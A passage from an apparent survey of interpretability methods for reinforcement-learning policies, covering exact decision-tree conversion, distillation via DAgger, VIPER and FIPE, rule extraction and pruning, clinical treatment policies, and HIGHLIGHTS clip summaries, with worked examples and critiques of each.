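Azeem and colleagues replace each long jump with a series of short ones. A node that would have jumped to a distant node now gives the special action "skip". The agent does nothing, the controller goes back one node, and this repeats until the controller reaches a node that gives a real action. Each of the nine later nodes then needs only two labels, one for staying and one for going back one node, so the total falls from 45 to 2 × 9 = 18. Azeem and colleagues prove that the new controller represents the same policy.

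On the first benchmark set, skips raised the average reduction factor from 13.5 to 16.37 for transitions and from 1.7 to 1.87 for actions. In one problem, however, they increased the size of the transition trees from 11,421 to 14,157 nodes.

Skips also make single decisions longer to follow. To understand the transition from n₉ to n₀, a reader has to trace nine skips instead of one jump. Lipton distinguishes two senses of simulatability, one concerning the size of the whole model and the other a single output. Skips usually improve the first and worsen the second.

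### "We are going in circles"

A small exact description can still be puzzling, as the Refuel problem shows. A rover has to cross a 6-by-6 grid from one corner to the opposite corner while avoiding an obstacle. It starts with eight units of fuel and uses one per move. The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes carries it two cells instead of one. The rover can sense nearby walls, its approximate fuel level and whether it is at a refuelling station, but in most cells it can't tell exactly where it is.

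The controller's tables have 50 rows for actions and 555 for changes of node. The corresponding trees have 39 and 45 nodes. The trees show that in the first controller node, the rover goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall, and refuels whenever it can. If it refuels at the station at (3,3), the controller moves to its next node, where the rover goes south to the edge of the grid and then east to the target.

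These rules are complete and correct, but it is hard to see from them what the rover is doing. It circles near its starting corner, where it can refuel, apparently because the ground is slippery. One step south and one step east take it from (1,1) to (2,2), but if it slips both times, it ends up at (3,3). Circling lets it keep trying for a lucky slip without running out of fuel, but no test in the trees represents this strategy.

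Azeem and colleagues report that, in all their case studies, it was easy to turn the trees into several English sentences that stated the policy's rules completely. Those sentences were not an intuitive explanation, mostly because the policies string together different behaviours over time. Each case did have an intuitive explanation, but a person had to find it. For Refuel, someone had to combine the rule "in the initial configurations we move to the south" with the later turns to the east, north and west, and recognise that "we are going in circles". Azeem and colleagues say that the trees made this insight possible, while the large, unstructured original tables did not. They describe the trees as a first technical step towards real explanations.

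The evidence for this is their own judgement. They call the test subjective because it consists of reaching an "aha, now I see" moment, and they report no experiment with other readers. Their finding that complete rules were not intuitive is fairly convincing because it counts against their own method. The claim that nobody could have got the same insight from the tables is weaker, because a patient reader might also have traced the rover's path from 50 rows of actions.

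Making the trees smaller would not necessarily have helped. In another of their cases, a robot can sense only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit, and it starts in one of four cells without knowing which. Each tree in its controller is a single leaf. The robot goes south once, west three times, south three times, and then east until it reaches the exit. These instructions are easy to follow, but a reader needs a map to work out why the robot goes west three times. Presumably this brings it to the western edge from any of the four starting cells, so its position is no longer in doubt.

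### Neural networks as trees

Neural networks also have an exact equivalent in tree form if their neurons use the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any input, each neuron is either on or off. Given which neurons are on, each output is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. A tree can therefore test the neurons one after another and then compare the scores of the actions.

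*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and three actions. If the second input is zero or less, the neuron is off and the actions score 0.001, 0 and 0. If the second input is positive, it becomes the score of action 3, which is the highest once it exceeds 0.001. The network is therefore equivalent to a single rule: take action 3 if the second input is above 0.001, and otherwise take action 1. The first input has no effect, and the network never chooses action 2.

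Larger networks rarely reduce to anything so simple. According to *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), a tree converted directly from a network grows exponentially with the network's size. Chang and colleagues leave out branches that no input can reach, and their tree grows only polynomially with layer width when the numbers of inputs, actions and layers are fixed. However, each test still compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, which is much harder to understand than a test such as "is left open?".

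Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) concede in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* that the trees their faster method produces may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate each input's importance and present those figures as the explanation. To save time and memory, their method builds only the branches that the training data use. An unusual input can activate the neurons in a new pattern, which requires another branch. Until someone adds it, the description may omit the kind of rare case for which people want an exact description.

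### Training a policy that is already a tree

Researchers can avoid conversion by training the policy as a tree from the start. *SPOT* (2025) calls this kind of optimisation notoriously difficult. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which slightly changes the output. Moving a threshold in a decision tree slightly usually changes nothing, until at some point an action flips.

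Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with trees whose tests are soft. In a differentiable decision tree, each node calculates

p = σ(α(w·x − c))

where x is the list of inputs, w their weights, c a threshold and α the steepness of the test. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Instead of choosing a branch, the tree follows both, one with weight p and the other with weight 1 − p, and then adds up the action probabilities in the leaves. Small adjustments now have small effects, so the tree can learn in the same way as a network.

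A soft tree is hard to read because every node can use every input and every leaf contributes to every decision. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) explains how to convert it into an ordinary decision tree. The steepness α goes to infinity, so that every test is either true or false. Each node keeps only the input with the largest weight, and its threshold is divided by that weight. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

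Any of these steps can change what the agent does. Suppose a node gives its two inputs weights of 0.6 and 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.55. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.75, so the test leans towards yes. The converted node tests only whether the first input is above 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92, and the answer is no.

Converting a soft tree to a hard one can change the action even if every test stays the same. Suppose a soft tree gives a weight of 60 percent to a leaf that chooses action A with probability 55 percent and action B with probability 45 percent, and a weight of 40 percent to a leaf that always chooses B. The soft tree gives B a probability of 67 percent, but the hard tree uses only the first leaf and chooses A.

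Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much harm this does. The 2021 paper cites Silva and colleagues as having shown that conversion is possible without a loss of performance. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found large losses. They also tested their own method, SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree directly. Higher returns, meaning less negative ones where the numbers are negative, are better:

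| Task | Soft tree | Same tree after conversion | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −310 | −1343 | −323 | −191 |

Marton and colleagues measured returns, not the share of actions that changed, but the return could not have fallen from 500 to 128 unless the converted tree acted differently in states that matter. They were promoting a competing method, and some of the loss may depend on how they trained the soft trees. Still, their results show that conversion does not reliably preserve the policy. Anyone who reads a converted tree as an account of the soft tree has to check its fidelity, as with any other surrogate.

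SYMPOL avoids the problem because its tree is hard throughout. Whenever the agent acts, each test compares one input with one threshold. SYMPOL treats the tests as if they were soft only when calculating how to adjust the tree. Its trees average about 50 nodes. This exactness can lower the return. In the spacecraft results, SYMPOL had the best of the trees compared, but its return was far below the network's. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another method that trains trees without imitating a network.

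Marton and colleagues also show what a reader can learn from such a tree. They trained an agent to cross a room containing lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner, and it succeeded consistently. Its tree showed that it had learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which in that room meant following the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree suggested it would. They then retrained it with the goal and lava in random places, and it solved the new rooms.

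This result is better than Refuel's because the tree showed that the agent had learned the wrong goal, which a perfect training record had hidden. It probably helped that its tests were about recognisable objects in particular places around the agent. As with the rover, though, someone still had to realise that "empty space on the left" meant "following the wall".

### What exactness preserves and what it leaves out

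An exact description is useful for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a system will or won't do. Anything proved about an exactly equivalent tree is also true of the network. Farooq and Iqbal did not have this advantage with their drones, because their trees only approximated the networks. Chang and colleagues propose using the tree for the proofs and leaving the network in control.

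They tried to prove that the mountain car reaches the flag within a given number of steps from any starting position between −0.11 and −0.10. They first encoded all the steps as one large logical problem. Even for a network with a single hidden neuron, the software needed more than 60,000 seconds once there were more than 38 steps, compared with 64 steps for the equivalent tree. A second method, which works through the run in stages and overestimates the range of states the car could be in, could handle 200 steps. It ran up to 21 times faster with trees than with networks on the mountain car, and up to twice as fast on a pole-balancing task. The starting positions cover only a narrow band outside the range where Gymnasium's runs begin, but the speed-up is still a benefit and does not depend on anyone understanding the tree.

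An exact description also preserves rare cases. Kinská and colleagues warn that leaving out a single crucial case can make a controller incorrect. Even a choice between equally good actions can matter. For example, if two rooms each have one door to the goal and one to the other room, and there is no penalty for delay, both doors in each room are equally good, because an agent that takes the longer way can still reach the goal from the next room. But a policy that always takes the connecting door goes back and forth forever. Kinská and colleagues use a small example with this structure to show why a tree-building program can't pick just any action that looks optimal. Copying the actual choices of a working policy avoids this loop.

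An exact description has the disadvantage of including cases that hardly matter. Kinská and colleagues describe a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without sliding into obstacles. The exact tree for its controller has 33 nodes. After they removed choices that did not affect the robot's chance of success, such as those in places it would never reach, the tree needed only 21 nodes to describe an equally good controller. Ringer and Tokic prune their trees because explicit policies often remain too large for people to understand reliably.

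Trees only partly show which decisions matter most, although Azeem and colleagues argue that they do so by placing these decisions close to the root. Tree-building programs normally give every state the same weight when they calculate entropy, as Kinská and colleagues note. A test near the root therefore separates many rows of the table well, but the agent may seldom encounter those rows, or a wrong choice in them may make little difference. Kinská and colleagues' tool can instead weight states by how often the agent visits them or by how much a wrong choice there would worsen the outcome.

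An exact description also reproduces accidents of how the policy was computed. One of Azeem and colleagues' controllers recommends tests and treatments for heart disease. Its first tree is easy to follow. It recommends starting with an electrocardiogram and considering an invasive procedure only if a stress test is positive. Later trees choose at random between treatments such as medication and angioplasty, because the software that computed the policy had stopped exploring the model at those points and filled the gaps with random choices. The trees reproduce the probabilities exactly, so a doctor reading them cannot tell whether a probability reflects medical uncertainty or a calculation that ended early.

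## Extracting a policy's main decision rules

Rules short enough to remember leave out most of what an exact tree contains. Researchers usually distil the policy into a surrogate, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, and then shorten the surrogate or rank its parts. At both stages they have to decide which of the policy's choices matter most, and different decisions give different explanations of the same policy.

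### Behaviour cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest way to distil a policy is behaviour cloning. Researchers run the original policy, record the action it takes in each state, and train the surrogate to predict that action from the state, as they would train any classifier.

The records cover only the states that the original policy reaches. For example, if a network always drives a car along the middle of a lane, the records contain no examples of steering back from the kerb. When the surrogate makes a small mistake and drifts, it enters states it wasn't trained on. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it even further from the states in the records.

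Suppose the surrogate errs in 2 percent of the states that the original visits, and every action after its first error is also wrong. It takes about 57 wrong actions on average in a run of 100 steps, and about 152 in a run of 200. A surrogate that recovered immediately from each error would average 2 and 4. Real surrogates presumably fall between these two extremes, but both extremes would score 98 percent when tested on the recorded states.

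### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this by training the surrogate on states that the surrogate itself reaches. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use it as follows:

1. Run the original for 10,000 steps and fit a first tree to its choices.
2. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and record the states it reaches.
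3. Look up the action that the original would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat until there are ten trees, test them all in the environment and keep the best.

In the driving example, the first tree drifts towards the kerb, and the third step then adds the missing examples of steering back. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) describes a more gradual version, in which the original policy and the surrogate share control and the original's share shrinks each round.

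DAgger must be able to query the original policy for an action in any state. This is easy if the policy is a neural network, but impossible if only a file of past decisions remains.

By the tenth round of DAgger, nine-tenths of the training states come from the trees' own runs. A small tree has few tests, and this training may use some of them on states that the original network never visits. That is sensible for a tree that will take over as the controller, but not for one meant to explain the network's normal operation. The last step also favours the controller, since it selects the tree that performs best rather than the one that copies the network most closely.

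### VIPER's weights

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, runs the same loop but gives each state a weight. Researchers also call this way of training Q-DAgger. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

or the gap between the state's value and the value of its worst action.

For example, a delivery robot might face two states in which it can go left or right. In the first, there is a pillar ahead, and both ways around it are equally good. In the second, there is a staircase on the left.

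| State | Return after going left | Return after going right | Original's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | 10 | 10 | left | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Staircase | −90 | 10 | right | 10 − (−90) = 100 |

Suppose the records contain 90 pillars and 10 staircases, and the surrogate has room for only one rule. Without weights, the best rule is "go left", which agrees with the original 90 percent of the time but sends the robot down every staircase. With weights, going left scores 90 × 0 = 0 and going right scores 10 × 100 = 1,000, so "go right" is best. It agrees with the original only 10 percent of the time but loses no return.

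Allowing a second rule would fix the first surrogate but not the second. The pillar states have a weight of zero, so nothing in the training favours a rule about them, and the explanation omits the original policy's tendency to pass pillars on the left. This omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants a safe robot, but it might matter to a person standing to the left of the pillar.

The weight is an upper limit on how much return an error can lose, because it is calculated as if the surrogate picks the worst action. If the robot could also stop at the staircase, for a return of 9, a surrogate that stopped would lose only 1 point, but the error would still have a weight of 100.

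Kohler and colleagues write VIPER's formula with the average return over actions in place of V(s). If this is a plain average, it can change which states get the most weight. Suppose a state has ten actions, each worth either 10 or −90, and the original policy always takes one worth 10. VIPER's formula gives the state a weight of 100 whether one action is worth −90 or nine are. The averaged version gives it a weight of 90 if one action is worth −90 but only 10 if nine are, so a state with only one safe action gets less weight than a state with nine.

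Some networks output only the probabilities of actions. For these, Bastani and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of the probability in place of estimated return. If the robot's network goes left at the pillar 99 percent of the time and right at the staircase 99 percent of the time, both states get a weight of about 4.6. The weight now measures how consistent the network is, so the harmless choice at the pillar counts as much as the vital one at the staircase.

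It is unclear how much the weighting helps in practice. Bastani and colleagues found that VIPER's trees for the video game *Pong* had fewer nodes than DAgger's and played as well. Kohler and colleagues used the standard version of the game and found no difference on average between VIPER and DAgger trees of the same size. They suggest several possible reasons, including poor estimates of return and the kind of tests their trees could use.

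Those tests mattered much more than the weights. Each could compare a threshold with the difference between two inputs, such as a player's current position minus its previous one. On Atari games, no tree limited to one input per test came close to the networks' scores. When tests could use differences, trees of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight games, and as few as 16 nodes were enough on some tasks.

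### Working from a fixed set of records

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, try to get the benefit of VIPER's weights without querying the original policy again. They train a linear surrogate to choose actions that score highly on the original's own estimates while keeping its probabilities close to the original's. A setting controls how much the second goal counts.

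The researchers first tried the method on two control problems. On a mountain car with 50 levels of push, behaviour cloning alone was enough, because small errors have little effect there. The other problem was balancing a pole with 100 actions, many of which the researchers had deliberately given the same effect. On this problem, the estimates of return made the surrogate's performance better on average and steadier, because the surrogate no longer had to copy the original's choice among equivalent actions.

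Dispoto and colleagues then distilled an agent that traded a financial asset. The original agent used many inputs, most of which appeared important. In the surrogate, two inputs dominated, the quantity buyers wanted at the best current price and the quantity sellers offered. They summarise the strategy in one rule, buy when buyers want more than sellers offer and sell when they want less. The rule is profitable if trading costs nothing, and it makes sense because an excess of buyers tends to push the price up.

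A trader could remember this rule after hearing it once. But it is two steps away from the original policy, because it summarises only the largest weights of a surrogate that approximates that policy. Dispoto and colleagues compare the surrogate's profits with the original's, but do not measure how often the one-line rule would make the same trade.

### FIPE: adding fidelity to the training signal

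Liu and colleagues object that methods such as VIPER chase reward and never aim at agreement for its own sake. When the surrogate and the original then choose different actions, the surrogate's rules explain a decision that the original did not make. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

adjusted return = return − η(π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))²

Here π(a|s) and π̂(a|s) are the probabilities that the original and surrogate policies give to action a in state s, and η sets the size of the penalty for a mismatch. If η is zero, only the return counts.

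Optimising this directly is too difficult for complex tasks, so they approximate it. After each round of collecting data, they fit a new tree and keep it only if its adjusted return is higher than the old tree's. They also store up to ten ranked trees and run short contests between trees next to each other in the ranking. The winner moves up, and they remove the lowest-ranked tree when the store is full.

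They tested FIPE on small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where the original policy was a network commanding a whole team. DAgger, VIPER and FIPE all produced decision trees. For FIPE they also tried a support vector machine, a classifier that draws boundaries between actions in the space of inputs.

| Battle | Surrogate | Same action as the original | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
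| Three against three | DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% |
| Three against three | VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% |
| Three against three | FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Eight against eight | DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Eight against eight | VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Eight against eight | FIPE tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Eight against eight | FIPE support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree was both a closer copy and a better player. This is consistent with Bewley's argument that one has to choose between the two aims, since a tree that is bad at both can improve at both. In the larger battle, FIPE's gain in agreement over DAgger was only 2.4 percentage points.

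Three of the four surrogates in that battle agreed with the original at rates within half a percentage point of one another, yet VIPER's tree won almost no battles while another of the three won nearly four in five. VIPER's weights are meant to protect the return. Liu and colleagues think they failed here because the states with high weights resembled one another, so VIPER discarded most of the records of unusual situations. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and it would be good to see the result replicated independently.

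The support vector machine is hardly an explanation, because a reader can't follow it as a list of conditions. The same is true of the surrogate that did best in the smaller battle, with 92.3 percent agreement. It copies the action of the stored examples most similar to the current situation, and it can store up to 30,000 of them. Liu and colleagues measured wins, reward and agreement but not the size of the surrogates, so their results can't show how much intelligibility was lost in gaining the extra fidelity.

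### What makes a rule a main rule

Distillation usually produces more rules than a person can take in. Suppose the delivery robot's policy has four rules, one for each situation it meets, and the explanation has room for only two.

| Situation | Share of decisions | Original's action | Loss from the worst action | Share × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 90% | drive on | 1 | 0.90 |
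| Pillar | 8% | pass on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Closed door | 1% | wait | 5 | 0.05 |
| Staircase on the left | 1% | keep right | 100 | 1.00 |

Selecting rules by frequency gives an explanation that consists of the corridor and the pillar. It covers 98 percent of what the robot does but omits the staircase. Selecting them by expected loss keeps the staircase and the corridor but omits the pillar. One could also merge equally good actions, so that the rule for the pillar becomes "pass on either side". That is accurate advice for driving the robot but a poor prediction of what this robot will do. Each of these criteria has a counterpart in published methods.

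### Pruning by visits and return

Ringer and Tokic cut back their distilled trees in three ways. One caps the depth and replaces everything below the cap with the most common action there. Another replaces a branch with a single action when that action is dominant enough, as measured by impurity, 1 − Σp², where each p is one action's share of the training examples in the branch. A branch with 95 percent "left" and 5 percent "right" has an impurity of 0.095, so it would probably become "left". Both of these methods depend on how common an action is and ignore its purpose.

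The third method also starts from frequency. It runs the tree, counts how often the agent passes through each node, and removes the nodes with the fewest visits. Some rarely visited nodes are crucial, however, which is why Ringer and Tokic make each cut depend on the return. The lowest return they accept at step i is

min(max(Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where Rᵢ₋₁ is the return after the previous cut, Δ the largest loss allowed per cut, Φ an absolute floor, and Γ the original return minus Δ. Say the unpruned tree earns 500, Δ is 25 and Φ is 400. The first cut must leave at least 475. If it leaves 480, the next must leave at least 455, and so on down to 400. If a lucky cut raises the return to 520, the next requirement is still only 475, because Γ caps it.

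Since testing is slow, the program removes nodes in batches. If the tree fails the test after a batch is removed, the program splits the batch in half and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes the tree needs.

This third method did best in most of the tasks tested, which suggests that visits and return together are a better guide for pruning than the shape of the tree. In pole balancing, one of its last steps cut the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. The performance that pruning can preserve depends on the distillation. The mountain-car tree had a return of −102 before any pruning, compared with −101 for its network, but the tree for a simulated two-legged walker had a return of 1,815, compared with 3,917 for its network.

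The return test keeps a rare branch only if removing it lowers the average return by more than the allowed amount, so the test can discard a branch that prevents a rare disaster. Suppose a branch prevents a loss of 500 points that would otherwise occur in one run out of a thousand. Removing the branch lowers the average return by half a point, far less than the 25 allowed in the example, and the loss would probably not occur at all in a benchmark of a hundred runs.

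### Rules that exploit equally good actions

In many states an agent has several good actions, and its choice among them makes the policy look more complicated than it is. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) lets the rule learner choose whichever of these actions gives the simplest rules. It accepts as correct every action whose probability is at least 90 percent of the most probable action's. If the original policy jumps with probability 0.48, moves right with 0.45 and does something else with 0.07, the threshold is 0.432, so jumping and moving right are both correct.

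This relies on the original policy giving similar probabilities to actions of similar quality. Coppens and colleagues chose a training algorithm that produces such policies. If a network always passed pillars on the left, its probabilities would not show that passing on the right was just as good.

Their program then adds rules one at a time. It scores each candidate by

share of states covered × (accuracy on those states − accuracy over all states)

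where accuracy is the share of states in which the rule's action is acceptable. Suppose "right" is acceptable in 80 of 100 states. A rule that covers 50 states and is correct in 45 of them scores 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.05. A rule that covers 10 states and is always correct scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02. The program prefers the first and accepts its five errors.

They show the effect on a 20-by-20 grid in which an agent must reach the top right corner and avoid some mud near the middle. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. An ordinary rule learner that picks one of the two at random for each cell produces a patchwork of rules. Their learner produces two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. Neither rule takes the mud into account, because the muddy region is too small to affect the scores much. A second phase splits the first rule into six, which steer the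 agent round the mud and restore the best possible return.

The two rules summarise the task well, but they may be wrong about the agent. If the agent tended to go up first, it would travel from the bottom left corner along the left and top edges of the grid, while the path given by the rules follows the bottom and right edges. Both paths take 38 moves, and they share only their first and last cells. Someone who used the rules in a forward simulation test would get nearly every step wrong.

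Coppens and colleagues also applied the method to a network that plays a level of a *Mario* game. The network's input describes a 10-by-10 area around Mario, with 24 possible contents for each square. They extracted ten rules from 50 episodes. One rule is to move right when a particular square contains a brick and another contains a red coin. Seven of the ten rules end in "jump". Jumping is most often the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the ten rules don't earn a high return.

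In the second phase, they run the network again and record every state in which the rules would have chosen a different action. The program assigns each of these states to the rule that got it wrong, then splits that rule into more specific ones. The refined list did about as well as the network over 50 episodes. But one of its rules has seven conditions, up from two in the rule it came from, and its action is "right" instead of "jump".

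The rules that a person can read don't produce good play, and more effective rules are much harder to read. Coppens and colleagues keep both in a hierarchy, with each refinement listed under the general rule it corrects. This seems a good way to keep near-duplicate rules from cluttering the list, as long as readers know that the top-level rules alone aren't enough to finish the game.

### The most common cases first

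*AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler order in a tool that helps data scientists train agents for business decisions such as managing stock. The user picks an agent and a range of its test episodes, and the tool extracts rules from the agent's recorded choices. The first rule covers as many cases as possible, the second covers as many of the remaining cases as possible, and so on. A chart shows the share of cases that each rule covers.

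This order helps a reader who stops early, because the rules read so far cover as large a share of cases as the method could fit into that many rules. It also puts the exceptions last. For a stock-control agent, the first rule might well be to order nothing while the shelves are full, and the rule for a sudden shortage could be near the bottom.

Weidele and colleagues note that using more episodes makes the rules more accurate, but that episodes from early in training may not represent the finished agent. If a user includes them, the rules describe a mixture of the finished agent and its less trained versions.

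Frequency can also decide what goes into each rule. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses trees to model how clinicians treat rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It then builds policies from the treatment clinicians chose most often in each kind of patient state. DAgger can't be used here because nobody can ask those clinicians what they would have done in a new case. If 55 percent of clinicians gave one treatment and 45 percent another, the rule contains only the first, and a reader can't see that clinicians were divided.

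### Decisions on which clinicians differ

Zhang, Wang, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2022) do the reverse in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, keeping only the controversial choices. They studied intensive-care patients with hypotension, or low blood pressure. Clinicians can give these patients fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both or neither. Across 15,653 recorded stays, they gave neither in 83 percent of the hourly time steps. A list of rules ordered by coverage would therefore probably begin with "do nothing", which is correct most of the time but of little use to a doctor.

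Zhang and colleagues train a program to predict clinicians' treatments and use it to learn which patients count as similar. For each moment when a patient had low blood pressure, they find very similar moments in the records. If clinicians gave one treatment in at least 20 of these and another treatment in at least 20, the original moment is a decision point. They group the decision points into regions, splitting any region whose patients differ too much. This reduced 102,844 moments to 19 regions. A standard algorithm computes the best treatment for each region, and the policy follows usual practice everywhere else.

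The result fits in a single chart with 19 columns, so the group could compare three versions side by side, one for each definition of a good outcome. The versions mostly agreed. On past data, the version based on survival had an estimated score of −0.30, against −0.67 for the clinicians, where higher is better. Zhang and colleagues warn that such estimates have major limitations and don't establish that a treatment is effective or even safe. They see the estimates as a reason for experts to inspect the recommendations, and clinicians' comments on earlier versions led to changes.

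The regions come from clinicians' records, and the policy is readable from the start. This is not distillation, because there is no network to be faithful to. But the criterion could be applied to any policy with several experts to compare, and it preserves the places where advice might change what somebody does, which the others lose.

However, disagreement is a poor measure of how much a decision matters. If several people drove the delivery robot, some would pass the pillar on the left and others on the right, but all would avoid the staircase. The method would then select the pillar, where either side is fine, and omit the staircase. Something similar may have happened in the two regions with the most severely hypotensive patients. Clinicians disagreed there, and two of the three computed policies recommend no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any treatment probably leads to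 a poor outcome in these cases.

A reading of the notes on 50 patients did not explain why clinicians had departed from the recommendations. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing a drug as tolerated, but no reasons for particular decisions. The regions therefore show where clinicians differ but not why, and some of the differences may come from things that clinicians could see but the records left out.

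### A sepsis policy in shallow trees

In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles took a network that had learned to treat sepsis from the same database of intensive-care records and distilled it into shallow decision trees. The trees chose the same treatment as the network at least 99.8 percent of the time.

That is a closer match than Farooq and Iqbal's much deeper trees achieved with their drones' networks. The most likely reason is that the sepsis network's choices were simple or varied little from patient to patient. The two decisions in a thousand that didn't match could involve unusual patients whom the network treated differently.

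The policy changed much more before the distillation. The first version of the network agreed with clinicians on only 23.1 percent of decisions. Lan and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded imitating clinicians, and agreement rose to 90.6 percent with no loss in the policy's estimated value. If both figures refer to the same decisions, the two networks must differ on at least 67.5 percent of them, because that is the gap in their agreement with clinicians. A tree that copies the second network almost perfectly therefore doesn't show how the first made decisions, although the two have similar estimated values.

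## Explaining a policy through examples, highlighted inputs and rewards

Rules are hard to read when a policy's input is a screen full of pixels, as with the numbered features in Qian and colleagues' *Ms. Pac-Man* tree. The game itself is much easier to follow, so an explanation can instead show clips of the agent playing, highlight the inputs that influenced a move, or show which rewards the agent expects from that move. These explanations are easy to understand but omit most of the policy, so what a person learns about the policy depends heavily on how the material is chosen.

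### Choosing which moments to show

Most of a recorded run is routine. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, reduces it to a few short clips. It needs a policy, the policy's estimates of expected return, and a simulator. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, give its formula for the importance of a state:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

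When a policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, this gap between the best and worst actions equals VIPER's weight, but HIGHLIGHTS uses it to choose what to show people.

The program runs the agent and keeps a list of the most important states so far. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one on the list, the program replaces that one with the new state and saves the surrounding steps for context. In the original experiments, it ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each. The most important states often look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one on the list. The list can then also include less important states of a different kind.

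For the Atari version of *Ms. Pac-Man*, Huber and colleagues had to change the formula to use the gap between the best and second-best actions. The game has nine actions, some of which are interchangeable in many places, such as "left" and "up-left", and two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action may have an arbitrarily low estimate for it, which makes the worst action a poor reference point.

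This can change which clips people see. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section can go right, go left or stop:

| Situation | Right | Stop | Left | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase on the left | 10 | 9 | −90 | 100 | 1 |
| Junction, parcel on the right | 10 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Pillar ahead | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

If there is room for only one clip, the original formula selects the staircase and the revised one selects the junction. The revised formula also handles duplicate actions poorly, although they were the reason for the revision. If "left" and "up-left" would both save Pac-Man from a ghost, the gap between them is zero, even if the other seven actions are fatal.

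Amir and Amir tested their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, on 88 people, who had to pick the better of two Pac-Man agents. People did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with clips drawn at random from the agent's play. Huber and colleagues ran a larger study, with 133 people recruited online and three new agents. One agent trained on the ordinary game score. Another got rewards only for eating power pills, which make the ghosts edible for a while. The third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

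Each participant saw five clips per agent, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the agent. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf.

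| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Guessing would pick the better agent half the time, so random clips alone were almost useless for that task. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores with or without saliency maps, but it significantly improved the choice of agent only without them.

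### What a selection of clips leaves out

Every clip shows something the agent did, so a clip can't be wrong in the way a surrogate can. Errors come from what viewers infer about the behavior they aren't shown. Huber and colleagues' summaries showed five moments with ten steps on either side of each, for a total of 105 steps, or about 1 percent of the 10,000 they had recorded for each agent.

This 1 percent is unusual by design because it is selected for importance. Someone who has seen only the delivery robot's most important moments might think it spends most of its time near staircases. Random clips would correct that impression, but nine out of ten would show an empty corridor.

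A bigger problem is that the importance scores come from the agent's own estimates. Suppose the robot has never learned that wet floors are slippery. It expects about the same return from every action on a wet floor, so the state gets a score near zero and HIGHLIGHTS omits the clip that would have shown the danger. The summary is good at showing how the agent handles dangers it has learned about, but it tends to leave out the others. It also can't include situations that never came up in the simulations.

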